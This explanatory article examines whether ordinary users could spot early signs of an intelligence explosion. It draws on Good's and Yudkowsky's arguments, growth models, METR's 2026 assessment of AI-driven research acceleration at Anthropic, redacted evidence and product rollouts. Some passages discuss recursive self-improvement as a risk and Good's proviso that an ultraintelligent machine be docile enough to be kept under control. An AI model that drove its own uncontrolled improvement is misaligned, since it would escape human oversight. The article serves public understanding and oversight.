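# Whether ordinary users can recognise the early signs of an intelligence explosion, and why societies overlook rapid change

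## What an intelligence explosion is and what would count as an early sign

An intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), in which each generation of AI systems shortens the time needed to make the next. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, mostly as speculation about machines far in the future. It became a practical question in the mid-2020s, when AI companies began using the systems they were building to do parts of their own research. Economists are now trying to measure how strong the effect is. Most people encounter AI outside this research, through chatbots, office software or news stories. Whether they could tell that an intelligence explosion had begun depends first on what it would look like from outside, which depends on how it works.

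### Good's argument

The idea's best-known author is Irving John Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) dates Good's first statement of it to 1959. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined engineers raising a machine with the latent intelligence of "the baby Newton", teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He thought an "explosive" development of science would follow, far faster than any before it. If medicine made giant strides every month, as he imagined, nobody could miss the change. He guessed that this would happen in 1978, though he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling.

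The version people quote comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

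Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because his premises establish only that a machine could design a better one, not how much better it would be or how long the next step would take. If every step brought half the gain of the step before, the machines would keep improving, but their total gain would never reach twice the first. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) therefore recast the thesis as a question about returns, meaning how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve AI. Low returns give what Yudkowsky called a fizzle, middling returns a "combustion" that resembles ordinary economic growth at a faster pace, and high returns an explosion.

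In present-day AI, the loop involves a company's whole research department, and no single machine has to rewrite itself. Researchers propose a change to the way a model learns, write the code, test it on small models and keep what works. AI systems take over some of this work, so the department tests more ideas each month. Some of those ideas reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of capability, so the company can use the same chips to train a more capable model or run more copies of the old one. The new model then does a larger share of the research, and the cycle repeats.

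People expect this loop to matter because AI research effort could grow much faster than human research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 percent a year. It estimates that, if current trends held, AI research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year after matching human effort. These figures do not measure how much progress the added effort would produce.

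### A simple growth model

Call the capability of AI A, and suppose that research input rises in proportion to A, because AI does the research. Ideas also get harder to find. Let r be the number of doublings of capability that one doubling of research input buys. Each doubling of A then makes the next gain of the same percentage 2^(1/r) times as expensive, so the difficulty of progress rises as A^(1/r). Dividing the input by the difficulty gives the growth rate of A:

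growth rate of A ∝ A^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, growth speeds up as AI gets better. If r is exactly 1, growth stays exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows down even though AI is doing all the research. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. This is the simplest case of a formula in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). The full formula adds an exponent to account for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel and for the limits that a fixed amount of computing power puts on experiments.

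Take a first doubling of 12 months. With r = 2 the next three doublings take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. With r = 1 they stay at 12. With r = 0.5 the next two take 24 and 48. Set out by date, with capability at the start equal to 1, the paths look like this:

| Months from the start | r = 2 (speeding up) | r = 1 (steady) | r = 0.5 (slowing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
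| 18 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 24 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 36 | 68 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

The three columns are nearly the same for the first year, and at six months the path that ends in an explosion is slightly below the other two. After a year and a half it is about 12 percent above steady growth. A measurement with a 15 percent error would hide that gap, and nobody's impression of a chatbot is nearly that precise. By three years, the explosive path is more than eight times as high as steady growth.

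The real value of r may well be closer to 1, which would make the start even harder to see. Davidson and Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, estimate a range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the simple formula gives 10.7 months for the second, about six weeks less. Their estimate applies to a company that has already automated all of its AI research and whose computing power stays constant. Under those conditions, they think there is about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress at recent rates would fit into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten would. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures.

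Taken literally, the formula with r = 2 sends capability to infinity after about 41 months. Some economists reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. No physical process will do this, and Davidson and Houlden include a ceiling in their model, lowering r as software approaches it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that growth of this kind requires the time for one trip round the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero, and that growth can outpace any exponential without reaching infinity. In the broader and more common sense of the term, an intelligence explosion requires only that each generation arrive sooner because of the last.

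Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to illustrate how someone watching only a curve could miss the start of runaway growth. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction by pulling a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite, six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m., Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the count would not level off. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. The last rise would have begun like all the others to someone who knew only the instrument readings. Fermi could predict the change because he had calculated how many new neutrons each neutron would produce. Yudkowsky says that he is not arguing by analogy, and that nobody understands the returns on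 machine intelligence as Fermi understood uranium.

### Weak and strict recursion

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean at least two things. In the weak sense, AI is one input to AI research, alongside human researchers, chips, data and money, and people decide what to work on. This is common in the history of technology. Engineers, for example, have long used computers to design the next computers. In the strict sense, AI systems plan and carry out the development of their successors with little or no human work.

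The evidence for weak recursion is good. Anthropic says that its AI model Claude writes about 80 percent of the code it adds to its own systems. There is much less evidence for strict recursion. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that recent gains cluster in tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. He points to an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished human papers. The agents managed the engineering but did poorly at choosing hypotheses and at noticing that an approach had failed. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI already runs its own research, though a test of mid-2026 models is weak evidence about their successors.

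Strict recursion, in which an AI builds its successor unaided, is also the wrong early sign to wait for. Cunningham and colleagues show that full automation of AI research does not guarantee acceleration, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Acceleration can also start before full automation, because in their models it depends on the strength of the whole feedback loop, which can be strong with people still in it. Someone waiting for strict recursion could miss an intelligence explosion that at first looked like a very productive year at a company full of human researchers.

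### Five claims behind "it is taking off"

Someone who says that AI is taking off may mean that AI is useful, that it is improving, that the improvement is speeding up, that AI is causing the speed-up, or that the speed-up will sustain itself. Each claim requires more evidence than the one before, and people switch from one to the next in conversation without noticing.

One good experience is enough to show a user that AI is useful, as when a chatbot turns a nurse's rough notes into a clear letter. To know that AI is improving, the nurse has to compare systems over time, for example by noticing that last year's garbled the drug names and this year's does not.

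An impressive product shows a user the level AI has reached, and comparing it with an older product shows that AI has improved, but not that progress is speeding up. Detecting acceleration means comparing two increases, which takes at least three dated measurements on a scale where equal steps stand for equal amounts of progress. Everyday use provides no such scale, though public capability indices are an attempt at one. Steady exponential growth also produces astonishing products all the time. In the middle column of the table, AI gets twice as good every year forever, and each release improves on the last by more than the previous one did, even though the growth rate never changes.

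Even if good measurements showed that progress had sped up, AI might not be the cause. Companies have also been buying more chips, hiring more researchers and spending more on experiments, and any of these could speed up progress without any help from AI. Separating the causes requires knowing what went into the research, and companies keep most of that information private. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, tried to separate them for Anthropic in November 2026. Salvaggio reports that METR found progress on benchmarks running at about twice the earlier rate and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty".

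Even a speed-up that AI has caused may not last. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no further growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing. They estimate that this requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public score that combines many benchmarks, to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, and rising. They also describe two ways a "growth spurt" could stall. AI might help with only one of two components that a model needs, so that the other limits overall progress. Or the component it improves might be near its limit, as with software that already runs at 50 percent of its possible efficiency and so can at most double in speed.

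### What counts as an early sign, and for whom

An early sign is an observation that is more likely if AI is speeding up its own development than if progress continues at its old rate. Whether an observation qualifies does not depend on how startling it is.

This is the test used in Bayesian statistics, which Good was among the first to advocate. A person starts with a degree of belief and revises it according to how well each rival explanation predicted the evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI has begun to speed up its own development. A new chatbot then comes out that is clearly better than the last. She would have expected this with 95 percent probability if the speed-up were real and 90 percent if it were not, so her estimate rises only to 10.5 percent. Now suppose she instead learns from a reliable source that one company's models are improving twice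 as fast as before, while its spending on chips and staff grows at the old pace. If she thinks this is six times as likely with a speed-up as without one, her estimate rises from 10 percent to 40 percent. The figures are only illustrative, but they show that a heavily publicised release can be much weaker evidence of a speed-up than a little-noticed report about a company's progress and spending.

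The spending matters because faster progress could simply mean that investors have paid for more computing. Faster progress by itself is strong evidence against the explanation that progress is continuing as before, but it hardly helps to rule out the extra computing as the cause. A strong early sign of an intelligence explosion has to be surprising under both explanations.

Whether people recognise an early sign also depends on what they already believe. According to Gizmodo, Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability because no evidence could have changed his mind if he had started at zero. A reader who is certain that AI cannot speed up its own development will likewise fail to recognise even a strong early sign. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and treat ordinary product launches as signs, if they are certain that AI is already speeding up its own development.

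An ordinary user is someone who uses AI products or follows general news but has no inside access to an AI company and no training in measuring AI. The nurse is one, and so is a retired teacher who has never opened a chatbot but reads a newspaper. A programmer who works with coding agents all day also counts, although she sees AI's ability in one skill much more closely. Employees of AI companies, people who build benchmarks and officials with confidential briefings are not ordinary users.

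The AI capabilities that ordinary users see best may be the last to speed up. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve AI research from the broad ones that the rest of the economy uses, and show that the narrow kind can accelerate while the broad kind does not. They acknowledge that this separation is a strong simplification and that gains in coding or mathematics may spill over into other work. Until that happened, the nurse who uses AI to write letters would see them improve at about the usual pace.

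## Why the first evidence appears inside AI companies

Researchers at an AI company use its new models before customers do, and the company keeps records of how quickly its models improve and what the improvement costs. If AI begins to speed up its own development, the people building it are therefore the best placed to notice. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a statement quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, that because most research happens inside the leading companies, outside observers and policymakers find it difficult "to get a strong sense" of how fast progress is accelerating.

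### What employees can observe

Employees of AI companies see new models before customers do. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three models that Anthropic had built in the previous six months but had not released by early November 2026. METR knew them only by codenames. Training ended in July for Model 2, in August and September for Model 3, and in September and October for Model 4. Customers could judge Anthropic's progress only by the models it had already released.

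Employees also see how much work gets done. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day into the company's systems as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, worked out what this implies for a researcher's total output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In every model he tried, coding agents more than doubled output, though some of his colleagues disagree. The gain is smaller than eightfold because code is only one part of research. For illustration, suppose code counts for half of what goes into research and the inputs multiply together. Eight times as much code then gives √8 (about 2.8) times as much output. If code counts for a third, output doubles.

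A company can also track how much of the research its AI does. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that 132 Anthropic engineers, surveyed by the company in August 2025, said they could fully hand over up to 20 percent of their tasks to Claude, mostly tedious ones. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic put the share at under 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August, using its own models to make the ratings. The index and survey figures aren't directly comparable, because leading a piece of research is much more demanding than taking over a tedious task.

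Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, projected from Anthropic's figures that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. The blogger thezvi quotes this projection in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Six months of data can't support much confidence in it, and the remaining work may be harder to automate than the work Claude has already taken over.

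Insiders can also watch spending on AI agents. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the top tenth of researchers by spending were each using at least $7,500 worth of AI output a day by mid-August 2026, about double the level five weeks earlier. These figures come from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), where a forum commentator read them off a graph that OpenAI published. The true cost to OpenAI may be a tenth of these amounts if the graph uses the prices that customers pay. An investigator needs records like these, together with figures on hiring and training, to tell whether AI or money is behind faster progress.

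### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team examined such records at Anthropic. It published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, and data on how efficiently the company trained its models. The team also saw code output, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. It interviewed about 15 key employees on topics agreed beforehand.

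METR called this access unprecedented, but Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR was therefore checking and interpreting data that came largely from the company it was assessing.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how many points a year Anthropic's models gained on this index before and after October 2025. It found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, so that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old pace, in one. The result depends on how the comparison is made:

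| Comparison | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, after October 2025 against before | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95 percent interval excludes the possibility of no acceleration, but it is based on a single method of analysis. Across methods, the range extends down to 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration. The figure of 1.4 also suggests that part of the doubling is specific to Anthropic. Based on these numbers, an acceleration is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

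They also apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned progress on "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much. METR said its estimate might also be too high because it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, and because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. It said the estimate might instead be too low because some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, further automation could add more speed, and Anthropic's index had at times understated how much more useful the models had become in practice.

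METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. If Anthropic had kept multiplying its training compute at the same rate, that would have contributed to progress in both periods but would not explain why the second was faster. METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

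If the 80 percent refers to the added speed, a company moving at twice its old pace would move at 1.2 times the old pace without AI. AI would therefore make its progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is a large effect, but one input is a guess and the other is an uncertain measurement, and METR's researchers disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

METR had not expected this marked acceleration, which it wrote would be surprising because research effort brings diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi. If METR and a researcher who follows the subject professionally could be surprised, it is unreasonable to expect newspaper readers to have recognised the acceleration from the launch of a chatbot.

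### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic's employees described a much bigger change. In informal polls on Slack, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5, they had estimated about half that.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait weeks for a training run to finish, or spend the saved time on experiments of little value. In interviews, staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and made few contributions entirely on its own.

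METR has particular reason to distrust such estimates because it tested them in early 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the summary of the experiment. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Afterwards, the programmers estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20 percent, but it had increased it by 19 percent. The trial is good evidence that a skilled person can use AI every day and be wrong about whether it helps. It is no evidence that today's models slow anyone down, because the tools were far weaker than those of late 2026.

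An employee of an AI company can report that a model is a great help, but can't measure an acceleration from that experience alone. Estimating the rate of progress required the company's scores over time and its spending records.

### The picture without the unreleased models

Someone who saw only the public models could have reached a different conclusion than METR did. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a class of Claude models larger than Opus, its previous top class. A graph of the released models alone is compatible with a single jump when Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. thezvi, who thinks the acceleration is real and alarming, grants that this reading was valid until METR added the internal models' scores.

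A single jump in scores can have a simple cause. If Anthropic had merely trained a bigger model, its scores would have risen once and then kept improving at the old pace. A steeper slope after the jump means that each month brings more progress than before, which an intelligence explosion requires.

Including unreleased models also raised the estimate. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure was 1.9, which it said was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either number, so the internal scores matter more for distinguishing a jump from a steeper slope than for changing the estimate.

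They do not fully settle even that question. dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a moderately steeper slope also fit the data well. The slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks later, to give researchers time to learn to use the new model. dprkay's best guess was that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and had only recently reached 2 times the old rate. dprkay also acknowledged that the pattern might be noise, since the error bars are very large.

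Some internal models are less than a generation ahead of the public ones. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and took them to be different versions of the same systems. The internal versions scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than their public counterparts, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. Model 4 scored much better, and dprkay suspected that it belonged to the Mythos class.

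AI companies can also afford to use far more computing than ordinary users. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, put the companies' advantage at "like 10,000x" even when they use the same models as everyone else. The figure is loose, but the reasoning behind it is sound, because a company can set many copies of a model to work on a problem for days, while a subscriber asks one copy a question. A subscriber could therefore have the company's best model and still see little of what it does for research.

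Outsiders can learn something from public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's own tests of these models, which found that the skills that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Outsiders can therefore establish that progress is fast, but without the internal scores it is much harder to tell whether it is accelerating.

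### Catching up, hiring and spending

Some critics accept that Anthropic sped up but doubt that AI was the main reason. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of the publicly visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which a company can do quickly by adopting methods that others have already proved. The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models fits this argument, as does METR's concern that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. But a company that is only catching up should slow down once it has caught up. METR's data ran to October 2026, when Anthropic was already among the leaders, and METR still judged that Anthropic's pace had doubled.

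Hiring may also explain the acceleration, and the researchers who watched it happen do not all credit Claude. dprkay counted 11 researchers quoted in METR's report. Two mentioned hiring, which one called the biggest factor and the other put among the top two. A third favoured a cause unrelated to AI, but Anthropic blacked out what it was.

Higher spending is the broadest alternative explanation. Naam summarises an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much AI contributed. METR's finding on training compute addresses only part of this explanation, because a company can hold the growth of its training compute steady while spending much more on experiments, staff, data and AI agents, each of which could speed up research.

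Spending on agents is hard to classify. When a company pays for ten times as many hours of Claude's work on research, the extra progress comes from both AI and money, so it could reasonably be counted under either. For the question of an intelligence explosion, the classification matters less than whether the acceleration would continue if the spending stopped growing. METR's estimate of 80 percent does not directly measure that.

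### Short tasks in real research

Naam mainly objects that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in a real research department. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI, with tasks measured by the time a person would need. He finds that AI can complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI, or about six and nine hours.

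He adds that the length of the tasks OpenAI's models could handle grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the well-known forecasts implied. If so, a company's index could climb while its AI got only a little better at the work of building the next model.

This is strong evidence against treating a benchmark score as a measure of independent research ability, but weaker evidence against an acceleration, because progress can fall well short of a steep forecast and still be faster than it was a year earlier. A researcher who runs many agents at once on short tasks, and can check their work quickly, may also save hours a day even if no agent can be trusted alone for half an hour. Anthropic's staff told METR something similar about AI as an assistant.

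The tasks may also have changed. People tend to give a better tool harder work, so the success rate can stay flat while the tool improves. Naam's data also come from OpenAI and Google, while METR's come from Anthropic. Naam fairly complains that Anthropic has not published data of the same detail and quality. Such data would help to show whether Anthropic's rising index corresponds to better research.

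### Whether the acceleration has become self-sustaining

A single doubling in the pace of research is not an intelligence explosion. If AI assistance made Anthropic twice as fast but produced no further speedup, progress would continue at the new rate. In a self-reinforcing process, each generation would increase the rate again. Observers would need to see at least one more change in the rate to tell the two apart, and dprkay's suggested rise to 1.5 and then to 2 is based on too few models to count as one.

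METR's findings suggest that recursive self-improvement is under way at Anthropic in the weak sense but not in the strict one. METR looked for bottlenecks that might stop the process over the following 12 months. It found no strong evidence of any in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments, and concluded that further acceleration was a significant risk. It was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

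Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies two obstacles to rapid progress. A fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments a company can run at once, and training each new generation of AI can take months, however quickly its designers work. Both would slow progress, but Forethought thinks they may not stop it, because better algorithms have in the past reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so each new generation could take less time to develop.

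Other limits are financial. dprkay calculates that spending per researcher on AI agents can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable, even if the real cost is a tenth of the listed price. The share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on scored tasks, may already be too high to double again. If the 2026 acceleration came largely from increases like these, it could end within a year or so.

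thezvi reads the same evidence far less calmly. He says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that bottlenecks could appear or that the estimates could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate points to a feedback loop that is strengthening but is still too weak to sustain itself. METR's assessment is compatible with that. It raises the probability that an intelligence explosion has begun without making it more likely than not.

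### What Anthropic had told the public

Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but it disclosed much less about how close the speed-up was to the warning level in its own safety policy.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied heavily on evidence from inside the company, including tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the published evidence did not support it. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating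 it.

Anthropic published another risk report in August, this time acknowledging that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR also read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

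The factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has committed to for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, concluded after reading her colleagues' November assessment that Anthropic had already passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

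Part of the disagreement may be about what the factor measures. A company can improve its models twice as fast while AI's contribution is less than a doubling, as in the calculation that gave 1.7. "Not yet by a factor of 2" could then be literally true of AI's contribution. But METR, which had seen the private figures, still judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

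In September, Anthropic gave a more specific figure in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, putting the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. It then put the
speed-up at 1.7 times in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. A careful reader of these documents could have anticipated much of METR's result. But very few ordinary users read them, and someone who remembered only the August sentence would have concluded that the doubling was still some way off.

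### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal given the stakes.

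McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full. He wrote that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic was still weighing the drawbacks and benefits.

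The safety argument has merit, because publishing a technique that doubled the pace of AI research could help every competitor do the same. But the argument grows stronger as research accelerates, so the public would get the least evidence when the danger was greatest. The commercial argument is harder to separate from self-interest, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month.

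Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and points to OpenAI, which has published its models' success rates on real research tasks month by month. Outsiders can use such figures to check how well AI does research without competitors learning how to copy it. This is a good reply to the claim that safety requires keeping results secret, but it is less convincing for the causes of the acceleration, which may be impossible to describe without revealing the method. thezvi also wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get any report at all, and he endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version.

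Readers' trust in METR's judgement should depend partly on its independence. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it free access to their models. McCandlish said that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions, and several of those conclusions were unwelcome to Anthropic, including the criticism of its August report. This offers some reassurance about bias, but it can't replace the missing evidence, which even METR's and Anthropic's researchers found hard to interpret.

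McCandlish also promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. He cited METR's visit as a reason to let outside evaluators into AI companies, because reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture. At the time of the assessment, METR had that kind of access to only one company, so an equally large acceleration at a competitor that had not invited evaluators in could have gone unreported.

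## How new capabilities reach users, workplaces and economic statistics

A new AI capability reaches the public in stages. A company releases the model, or a weaker version. People try it on some of their tasks, firms reorganise work around it, and statistical offices count the results. A gain can shrink or arrive late at each stage, so customers may not notice when progress inside a company speeds up.

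### Access

Which of OpenAI's new models people could use in the second half of 2026 depended on their plan. In July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions: Sol, the flagship; Luna, designed for speed; and Terra, a compromise between them. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) reports that people on the free plan could use only Terra, and only in Work and Codex, the parts of ChatGPT meant for longer tasks and programming, while their ordinary chats stayed on an older model. In August, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), Luna became the default for free users.

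In September OpenAI introduced a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* reports that subscribers to Plus, the standard paid plan, could still use nothing better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the ordinary chat window, and that using Astra there required the more expensive Pro plan. In October paying users got GPT-6 Sol and free users got GPT-6 Luna, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*.

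| 2026 | Free plan, ordinary chat | Plus plan, ordinary chat | OpenAI's strongest released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | an older default | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Late August | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Late September | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| Late October | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |

The delays are short. Free users had a model called GPT-6 about a month after the first paying customers did. But the two models differed in capability despite sharing a name, so a free user could truthfully say in late October that she used GPT-6 without having tried the model in the September headlines.

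Some abilities don't reach the public at all. 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI offered its GPT-6 models first to members of Daybreak, its cyber-security programme, and the version of Astra it released to everyone else refuses advanced cyber requests. There are good safety reasons for this, but it means ordinary subscribers can't see for themselves how far AI has advanced in one of the fields that most worries governments.

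### Default settings

People also leave strong models unused even when they have access to them. The clearest evidence concerns reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering and do much better on hard questions. OpenAI began offering them in September 2024, but users had to pick them from a menu.

On 10 August 2025, three days after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7 to 24 percent (quoted in Willison, 2025). These daily shares don't measure how many people had ever tried one. Reasoning models were the most capable kind that OpenAI sold, but before GPT-5 more than nine in ten users in each group did not use one on a typical day.

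The shares rose because GPT-5 came with a router, software that automatically sent harder questions to a reasoning model. Stokel-Walker (2025), in *You're using ChatGPT all wrong*, uses Altman's figures to argue that the public reaction to GPT-5 was muted because so few people used AI to its full extent. This explanation is incomplete, because someone who had used reasoning models for months had little reason to be impressed, while a free user whose question went to one for the first time could have seen a year's progress in an afternoon. Wildeford draws this contrast in the subtitle of *GPT-5*, which calls the model a small step for intelligence and "a giant leap for normal people".

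People's own chats are a poor guide to the pace of AI progress. The big jump in capability that free users saw in August 2025 came from a change to a default setting, and the research behind it was much older.

In December 2025 OpenAI switched the default back, turning off automatic routing for free users and for Go, its cheapest paid plan, as Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) reports. Every prompt from these users now went to the fast model unless they chose otherwise. Pplware's *OpenAI predefine o modelo mais barato para utilizadores gratuitos no ChatGPT*, which relays reporting by Wired, says OpenAI made the change because reasoning was expensive and slow answers had reduced daily use. It adds that free accounts could ask one reasoning question a day, while Plus accounts could ask 3,000 a week. A free user might well have concluded that winter that AI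 had stopped improving. In August 2026 OpenAI gave free users a "Think" button for harder questions.

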